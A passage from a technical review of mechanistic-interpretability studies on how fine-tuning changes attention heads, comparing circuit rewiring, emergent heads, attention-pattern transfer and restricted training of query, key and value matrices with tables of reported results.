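
They then compared circuits at successive checkpoints, keeping the 5% of edges with the highest scores. Relative to the size of the original circuit, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes (the heads and MLPs). They conclude that fine-tuning mainly rewires existing components to form a new circuit, rather than just adding a few components to the old one.

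The objection is a good one, because an increase from 66% to 82% on the box task is weak evidence about abilities that the base model lacks. But a model can have a mechanism for a task and still score low on it. The base model got nearly half of the sums up to 100 right and did steadily worse as the numbers grew, as we would expect from a procedure that breaks down on harder cases. The two-step calculations, where accuracy started at 0.9%, are a better test.

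The comparison between edges and nodes is weaker evidence than it seems, because edges would tend to change more than nodes even if much of the change were noise. A head stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does, so if it loses five of its ten edges and gains five others, ten edges have changed but no nodes have. A useful baseline would be how much the edges of one checkpoint's circuit change when the researchers recompute it on a fresh sample of similar questions.

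The changed edges aren't all noise, though, since they seem to point to layers where training is useful. Wang and colleagues gave extra LoRA capacity either to the five layers whose edges had changed most or to five random layers. Accuracy on number sequences was 92.2% with the chosen layers and 81.7% with the random ones. On sums up to 300, it was 82.7% with the chosen layers and 77.5% with the random ones.

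They can't show what kind of work it is. Each edge from component $u$ to component $v$ has a score of roughly

$$\left|\,\Delta z_u\cdot \bar g_v\,\right|,$$

where $\Delta z_u$ is the difference in $u$'s output between a normal and a corrupted prompt, and $\bar g_v$ is an average gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to $v$'s input. An edge from a head can therefore become important through a change in the head's attention, in its content, or only in the sensitivity of later components.

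Sorting the edges by whether they enter a head's query, key or value would help show which part was strengthened. An edge into a query or key affects where the receiving head attends, while an edge into a value affects what it writes. Wang and colleagues don't report this breakdown. If most of the new edges entered through queries and keys, the rewiring would mostly be a change in where heads attend.

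### Heads that become important after training

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) compares circuits for mathematical problems before and after several kinds of post-training, and calls a head "emergent" if it appears only in the later circuit. SFT and distillation (training on a stronger model's worked solutions) added many heads, most of which remained in the circuit. GRPO added fewer, and these entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell. Park and colleagues contrast their finding with the entity-tracking result because the emergent heads play a negligible part in the base model but become critical after post-training.

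The strongest evidence comes from their own SFT runs. Disabling about ten of the emergent heads reduced scores on every benchmark, often almost to zero. The results for two distilled models, where they disabled five to ten heads at a time, are mixed:

| Model and heads disabled | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B, emergent heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
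| 1.5B, heads only in the base circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 7B, none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B, emergent heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |

AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. In the smaller model, disabling the emergent heads lowered all four scores, but on GPQA and AMC it lowered them less than disabling heads that had supposedly dropped out of the circuit. In the larger model, disabling the emergent heads raised three of the four scores. Each AIME contest year has only 30 problems, so the fall from 30.0 to 26.6 is a difference of one problem and the rise from 40.0 to 53.3 is a difference of four.

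A drop to zero is also hard to interpret. When Park and colleagues disabled heads chosen for trivia questions in the 1.5B model, all four scores in the table fell to zero. Setting a head's output to zero can put a small model into a state it never normally reaches, where it fails at everything. This may partly explain the near-total losses after SFT.

Park and colleagues also identified heads that had emerged after 100 steps of GRPO on grade-school word problems, and multiplied the outputs of those heads in the base model by 1.3. This comes close to testing the strict version of amplification. The base model's score on MATH rose from 56 to 60, but its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC fell. GRPO training improved all three scores.

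Halving the same heads' outputs raised the MATH score even more, to 63. Since both strengthening and weakening the heads raised the score, the gain from strengthening them is poor evidence that training improved the model that way. The result doesn't support the strict version, but it doesn't refute it either, because the factor of 1.3 didn't come from comparing content before and after training.

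### New mechanism or new input?

A head can become important after fine-tuning, and look emergent, even though its own matrices haven't changed. Suppose a head attends to any token that carries a certain mark, and would write 5 along a useful direction if it gave all its attention to one particular token. In the base model nothing marks that token, so the head gives it 0.01 of its attention, leaves the rest on a sink, and writes 0.05. Disabling the head has no visible effect. Fine-tuning then changes an earlier MLP so that it marks the token. The head now gives the token 0.7 of its attention and writes 3.5, and disabling the head ruins the answer.

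Running the head with each model's matrices on each model's inputs can distinguish this case from a new mechanism. The table shows what the head would write in three situations.

| Matrices | Inputs | Old head, new input | New matrices | Both needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | 3.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | 0.05 | 3.5 | 0.05 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

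Circuit comparisons and ablations measure only the first and last rows, which are the same in all three situations. The second row matters most. If the base model's matrices produce the fine-tuned head's output when given its inputs, the base model's head could already do this computation, though the MLP that marks the token may be doing something new.

Park and colleagues built the two circuits from different text, so there is good reason to suspect new inputs in their experiments. For the base model, the normal prompt contained the opening of one of its own answers, such as "To determine the molecular", and the corrupted prompt contained the opening of a reasoning model's answer. They reversed these for the reasoning model, so its normal prompt contained an opening such as "Okay, so I have this problem". Some heads may appear only in the reasoning model's circuit because they respond to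 that style of writing. Building both circuits from both kinds of text would show how many of the emergent heads remain.

Their own results for Qwen3-8B show that changing the text alone can bring heads into a circuit. Users can turn this model's explicit reasoning on or off through the chat template without changing its weights. With reasoning off, the circuit contained many heads that were absent with it on. If these heads had appeared after training, they would have counted as emergent.

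The extra heads that Prakash and colleagues found in the arithmetic-tuned models may not be new either. The search ranks heads by their effect but sets no cut-off, and the researchers started with 90 heads for Llama-7B and 200 for each arithmetic-tuned model before pruning. The growth from 72 heads to 175 may partly reflect these different starting numbers.

Some of the heads that supposedly joined the circuit after fine-tuning seem to have been useful before it. Prakash and colleagues ran Llama-7B with only one circuit's heads active at a time. Its accuracy was 66% with its own 72-head circuit, 69% with FLoat's and 77% with Goat's. Goat's circuit also omits 18 of the heads in Llama's, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the added heads.

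The clearest example of unchanged heads receiving new inputs is the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which followed hints once it received the SFT version's first 12 layers. Nobody has run the same test on the emergent reasoning heads.

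## Is training only one of the two parts enough?

Some experiments restrict training so that a model can change only what its heads write, or only where they attend, and measure how well it learns a task. Swaps between checkpoints instead separate the two kinds of change after ordinary training has made them. Restricted training shows what changing one part could achieve, but ordinary training may not make the same change.

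In the first example, the head writes 1 because it gives the user's opinion 0.2 of its attention and the opinion's projected content is 5. If the new behaviour requires the head to write 2, doubling either factor is enough. Both restricted runs would then succeed, and we still wouldn't know which factor fine-tuning changes when it can change both.

Failure can be more informative, since a change in attention alone can't make this head write more than 5. But a restricted run can also fail because of a bad learning rate or too little data.

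### Frozen matrices don't mean frozen patterns

The restrictions in these experiments differ in how much they leave free.

| What researchers hold fixed | What can still change |
|---|---|
| The attention patterns themselves | Content in every layer |
| The query and key matrices | Content, and also patterns, through altered inputs |
| Everything except one gain per head | The strength of each head's output, and later heads' patterns and content through altered inputs |

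*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) froze all four attention matrices in a language model and continued training the rest of the model on long texts. According to the paper, the attention patterns could still change because the inputs to attention and the normalization of queries and keys kept adapting.

Dong (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, went further and trained transformers whose query and key weights stayed at their random starting values. The models still formed induction heads and performed competitively on language modelling. Since the query and key weights never changed, the rest of the model must have learned to supply inputs that made those heads attend in useful ways. A model with frozen query and key weights can therefore still rely on changes in where its heads attend to learn a task, and researchers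 who want to exclude such changes have to fix the attention patterns themselves.

### Fixed patterns and new content

In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) fixed the attention patterns in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each one as a token. The "teacher" had learned to fill in hidden patches of ImageNet photographs without labels. The "student" had the same architecture but started with random weights. For each image, the frozen teacher computed attention patterns, and the student used them in every head of every layer while learning everything else from labelled photographs. The researchers call this attention copy.

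| Method | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 83.0% |
| Copying the pretrained model's patterns | 85.1% |
| Copying the fine-tuned model's patterns | 85.6% |
| Fine-tuning all the pretrained weights | 85.7% |

The pretrained attention patterns alone recovered 78% of the benefit of pretraining. Patterns that had adapted to the task added only another half a point. But with the patterns of a randomly initialized teacher, the student's accuracy fell to 72.7%, far below training from scratch.

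Attention copy worked less well when the pretraining images differed from those in the task. With a teacher pretrained on COCO, another photograph collection, it reached 83.1% on ImageNet, hardly better than training from scratch. Fine-tuning reached 85.2%. On iNaturalist 2018, a set of wildlife photographs, copying attention patterns from a teacher pretrained on ImageNet gave about half the benefit of pretraining.

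The student may have done worse on these tasks because they needed new attention patterns, or because it had to learn its content from scratch. A fine-tuned model starts with the pretrained model's content as well as its patterns. A cleaner test would start from all the pretrained weights and hold only the patterns fixed.

Attention copy also doesn't test amplification, because the student starts from random weights. Li and colleagues found that the student's internal features were about as different from the fine-tuned model's as an independently trained network's were. The student succeeded by combining old patterns with new content, which is nearly the opposite of writing the old content more strongly.

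A follow-up paper, *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026), measured how far the patterns move when training leaves them free to change. It used smaller vision transformers and 100 of ImageNet's categories. The student computed its own attention patterns, but a penalty during training kept them close to the teacher's. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Training | KL divergence from the teacher's patterns (nats) | Accuracy |
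|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 2.15 | 84.9% |
| From scratch, with patterns kept close to the teacher's | 0.017 | 88.2% |
| Fine-tuning the teacher's weights | 1.65 | 89.1% |

The 88.2% comes from reruns that completed their training schedule. Ponnock measured the divergence on the original runs, which a stopping rule had ended early, at accuracies between 82.5% and 88.0%. The difference in training length is unlikely to affect the comparison of patterns, because the patterns settled early and stayed close to the teacher's.

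The fine-tuned model started with the teacher's weights, so its attention patterns were initially identical to the teacher's. By the end of fine-tuning, they differed from the teacher's about three-quarters as much as those of a network that had no contact with the teacher. Yet the accuracy of the student that kept the teacher's patterns was less than one percentage point lower than the fine-tuned model's. In this case, fine-tuning changed the attention patterns substantially even though the original ones would have worked nearly as well.

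The old patterns also worked nearly as well on unusual images, such as sketches and deliberately difficult photographs. In the first runs, the student kept a smaller share of its accuracy on these images than the fine-tuned model did, by 1.8 to 5.8 percentage points. In the completed reruns, the gap was 0.1 to 1.1 points.

A large shift in attention patterns between two checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that the new behaviour required that shift. This is another reason not to judge the importance of a change in a language model from its attention maps. But the fine-tuned vision model may well depend on its new patterns now, because what its heads write developed alongside them. Restoring the teacher's patterns without retraining could badly hurt its performance.

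### The cost of fixing a pattern too late

Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, show how much this opportunity to adapt can matter. They trained a small language model with 124 million parameters and selected the quarter of its heads whose attention varied least between texts. They then replaced each of these heads' attention patterns with its average over many texts. Such a head attends by position alone, but its value and output matrices can keep learning.

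Making the replacement halfway through training raised the small model's final perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 0.77%. In a model with a billion parameters, the increase was 0.51%. Making the replacement after training had finished, when the rest of the model had no chance to adjust, raised the small model's perplexity by about 8%, roughly ten times as much as doing it halfway through.

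A swap between checkpoints resembles the late replacement because the model cannot adjust to the transplanted patterns, so it shows what the finished model depends on. Attention copy resembles the early replacement and shows what a model can learn to manage with. The two methods can lead to very different conclusions about the same heads.

The small penalty for early replacement also depends on which heads the researchers choose. Fixing the patterns of randomly chosen heads, with the same number in each layer, nearly doubled the penalty. Fixing the patterns of half the heads raised perplexity by 2.5%, while removing the same heads raised it by 3.0%. Fixed patterns may therefore do so little harm partly because the rest of the model can compensate for losing these heads entirely.

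All of this happened during pretraining, but the small models with fixed-pattern heads could still learn new tasks. After fine-tuning on film-review sentiment or yes-or-no questions, they scored within 0.8 percentage points of the ordinary model.

### Training only the values

Luo and colleagues instead trained only the value matrices of selected heads. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find the place on a screenshot that an instruction refers to, using 1,000 examples, and applied the learned correction only to image tokens. They also tried training other matrices in the same way. The table gives accuracy for the largest and smallest versions of the screenshots.

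| Matrices trained | About 4,200 image tokens | About 1,700 image tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 9.1% |
| Key | 29.6% | 13.8% |
| Value | 37.4% | 18.2% |
| Key and value | 34.8% | 15.5% |
| Query and value | 34.1% | 17.7% |
| All four | 34.4% | 20.5% |

Training the values alone clearly works, and training the keys alone achieves about half as much. But a correction to the values can change where heads in later layers attend. It can also partly substitute for a change in attention, because strengthening one image token's value has much the same effect as attending to that token more. So even though value training succeeds, the task may still require a change in how the model selects parts of the image.

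Training the keys along with the values gave worse results than training the values alone at all four image sizes that Luo and colleagues tested, by 2 to 5 percentage points. Training both could have reached the value-only solution by leaving the keys unchanged, so the drop must come from the training process. For example, the extra parameters may have overfitted the 1,000 examples, or the learning rate may have suited the values better than the keys. Chance may also play a part, since a difference of 2.6 points on the 581 test screenshots amounts to 15 screenshots.

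The ranking also depends on which tokens the correction applies to. Within a layer, changing an image token's query does not change what a text token receives from the image, so correcting only image tokens puts query training at a disadvantage. With ordinary LoRA, which corrects every token, training queries and values together beat training values alone at all four image sizes. Someone who saw only the image-token results might conclude that the task needed no change in the queries.

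### Is one gain per head enough?

The closest match to the strict version of amplification is a method that learns one number for each head. In *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting*, Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues (2026) replace each head's output $h$ with

$$h'=(1+\beta_h)\,h .$$

Training adjusts only the $\beta_h$ and leaves all the original weights frozen. This is the same as multiplying everything the head writes by $\lambda=1+\beta_h$. A positive $\beta_h$ amplifies the head, a negative one weakens it, and −1 turns it off. Llama-3.2-1B has 512 heads, so training adjusts 512 numbers, compared with 106,496 for the smallest possible LoRA.

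Oikarinen and colleagues tested the method on six text-classification tasks with four models. They included worked examples in the prompt for every method. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training examples | LoRA | One gain per head |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| 30 | 77.3% | 79.8% |
| 100 | 83.1% | 82.7% |

Rescaling existing outputs matched or beat LoRA on average when there were few examples. With about 300 or more, other methods did better, as we would expect if the tasks also benefit from changes that rescaling can't make. The researchers also suspect that rescaling will work less well for tasks that need fine control over the model's output.

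With ten examples, the gains beat LoRA partly because LoRA does poorly. On one task, recognizing the web addresses of phishing sites, LoRA trained on ten examples scored 66.8%, worse than the untrained model with the same examples in its prompt. The gains scored 79.4%. When there are so few examples, a method that can't change the model much can do less harm.

In Llama-3.2-1B, two heads in layer 15 received large positive gains on all four datasets the researchers analysed. These heads seem to help the model use the examples in its prompt. Turning both off reduced average accuracy from 70.7% to 66.8%, while doubling their outputs instead raised it to 71.7%. So the base model did have useful heads to strengthen, but strengthening these two improved accuracy by only one percentage point.

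A third head, in layer 14, received a large gain only on the phishing task. At the end of those prompts it attended only to the word "Phishing" in the examples, whatever the right answer was. On the other datasets its attention had no clear pattern. This is roughly what we would expect to see if training amplified a specialized head that the task needs.

These experiments show that amplification can be enough for a task, at least when there is little data. They don't show that LoRA or full fine-tuning works by amplification, because the gains were trained to improve the answers, not to match the change in content between two checkpoints. The natural next step is to fine-tune the same model with LoRA on the same examples, estimate $\lambda$ for each head from its content vectors, and compare the estimates with the learned gains.

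*LoFiT* by Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) describes an older method that also begins by learning gains, one for each entry of a head's activation just before the output matrix. Because these gains can differ, they can change the direction of what the head writes as well as its strength. The method uses them only to select the heads with the largest adjustments. It then discards them and learns a fixed vector to add to each selected head's activation.

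Adding a fixed vector to a head's output is the same as adding it to every token's content, so the finished model has a content shift but no rescaling. The shift is the same for every prompt and doesn't depend on where the head attends.

Yin and colleagues trained 32 heads of Llama 2-7B on each of three tasks: answering questions that invite common misconceptions, reasoning about family relationships, and reasoning from altered facts. Average accuracy rose from 37.3% to 73.7%, and it still reached 68.8% when they selected the heads at random. Evidently, training can produce most of the improvement through heads that were not chosen for their role in the task. Improvement from training a head is therefore poor evidence that ordinary fine-tuning would have changed that head.

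### Queries and values against all three

Many researchers who compare attention matrices want to know which ones are worth training. In *Theoretical Insights into Fine-Tuning Attention Mechanism*, Yao, Qian and colleagues (2024) trained LoRA corrections to different combinations of matrices in Llama-3.1-8B and RoBERTa-base, a smaller and older model. In the table, MNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, and QQP tests whether two questions mean the same thing. All the corrections have rank 8.

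| Matrices trained | Llama, MNLI | Llama, QQP | RoBERTa, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 80.2% | 86.4% | 74.9% |
| Key | 66.0% | 84.5% | 73.3% |
| Value | 86.2% | 86.5% | 80.9% |
| Query and key | 81.4% | 86.6% | 77.8% |
| Query and value | 87.1% | 87.4% | 82.0% |
| All three | 87.1% | 87.4% | 82.7% |

Training queries and values did as well as training all three matrices in Llama, but slightly worse in RoBERTa. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) notes a similar advantage for values in the original LoRA experiments, where training the value matrix beat training the query or key matrix on one task and roughly matched training all of them. The paper also uses an analysis of simplified attention to argue that training only the values can preserve a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

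The comparison that attracts the most interest is between training the queries and values and training the queries, keys and values. We can learn little from it about the two parts of a head, because training the queries can change the attention pattern even when the keys are frozen. Both options can therefore change where the head attends and what it writes.

The more relevant comparison is between training only the values and training only the queries and keys. In Llama, training the values scores almost five points higher on MNLI, and the two options score practically the same on QQP. Values may simply be easier to train, so the MNLI result doesn't show that the base model already attended to the right tokens and only needed to write something different.

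The head formula gives one reason why they might be. Let $g$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the head's output $h$, $c_j$ the content of token $j$, and $s_j$ its attention score. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_j}=A_j\,g,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}=A_j\,g\cdot(c_j-h).$$

A token's content receives a training signal whenever the head attends to the token and the head's output affects the loss. The token's attention score receives one only if the token's content also differs from the head's current output. If all tokens have the same content, the queries and keys receive no training signal.

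Yao and colleagues make the related point that when all the weights are close to zero, the gradients of the query and key matrices vanish but the value matrix's gradient doesn't, because the softmax always gives the tokens some attention. Pretrained weights aren't close to zero, so this explains at most part of what happens in fine-tuning. They also analyse very wide networks and conclude that the value matrix should have a higher learning rate than the query and key matrices. If so, any comparison that uses one learning rate for all the matrices partly measures how well that rate suits each of them.

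Their other theoretical argument concerns overfitting. They derive an upper limit on the expected gap between a model's performance on training data and on new data. The limit is lower when training adjusts only the queries and values, because fewer parameters are trained. This is a reason not to train the keys, but it would apply whatever the keys did in the model.

Efficiency results don't show how ordinary fine-tuning works, because many different changes can produce the same score. The change that training makes depends on gradient sizes, learning rates, the amount of data and what the base model lacks.

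Even how much each matrix changes varies between models. *TopoTuner* (2026) trains only value and output matrices, partly because these changed most when the researchers fine-tuned models on mathematical problems. That was true of Llama-3.1-8B and, less clearly, Mistral-7B, but in Qwen3-8B the key and query matrices changed most. The measure divides each weight's change by its original size, so weights that started close to zero may strongly influence the result.

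To learn what unrestricted training uses, researchers have to let all the matrices change and then undo some of the changes. In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) trained corrections to the queries, keys and values of Qwen2.5-0.5B together, then removed one kind at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The value corrections accounted for about 46% of the total effect, and the query and key corrections for about 27% each.

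The values had the largest single share, but the queries and keys, which determine attention, together had slightly more. These shares can't strictly be added, because they come from separate removals and the effects of the query and key corrections may overlap. The measure also counts any change in the probability of the model's preferred token, whether or not it improves the answer. Still, the result seems quite different from the Llama experiment on MNLI, where training the values alone came within one percentage point of training all three. The models and tasks differ too, but joint training seems to make considerable use of queries and keys even though a model can often learn a task almost as well without changing them.
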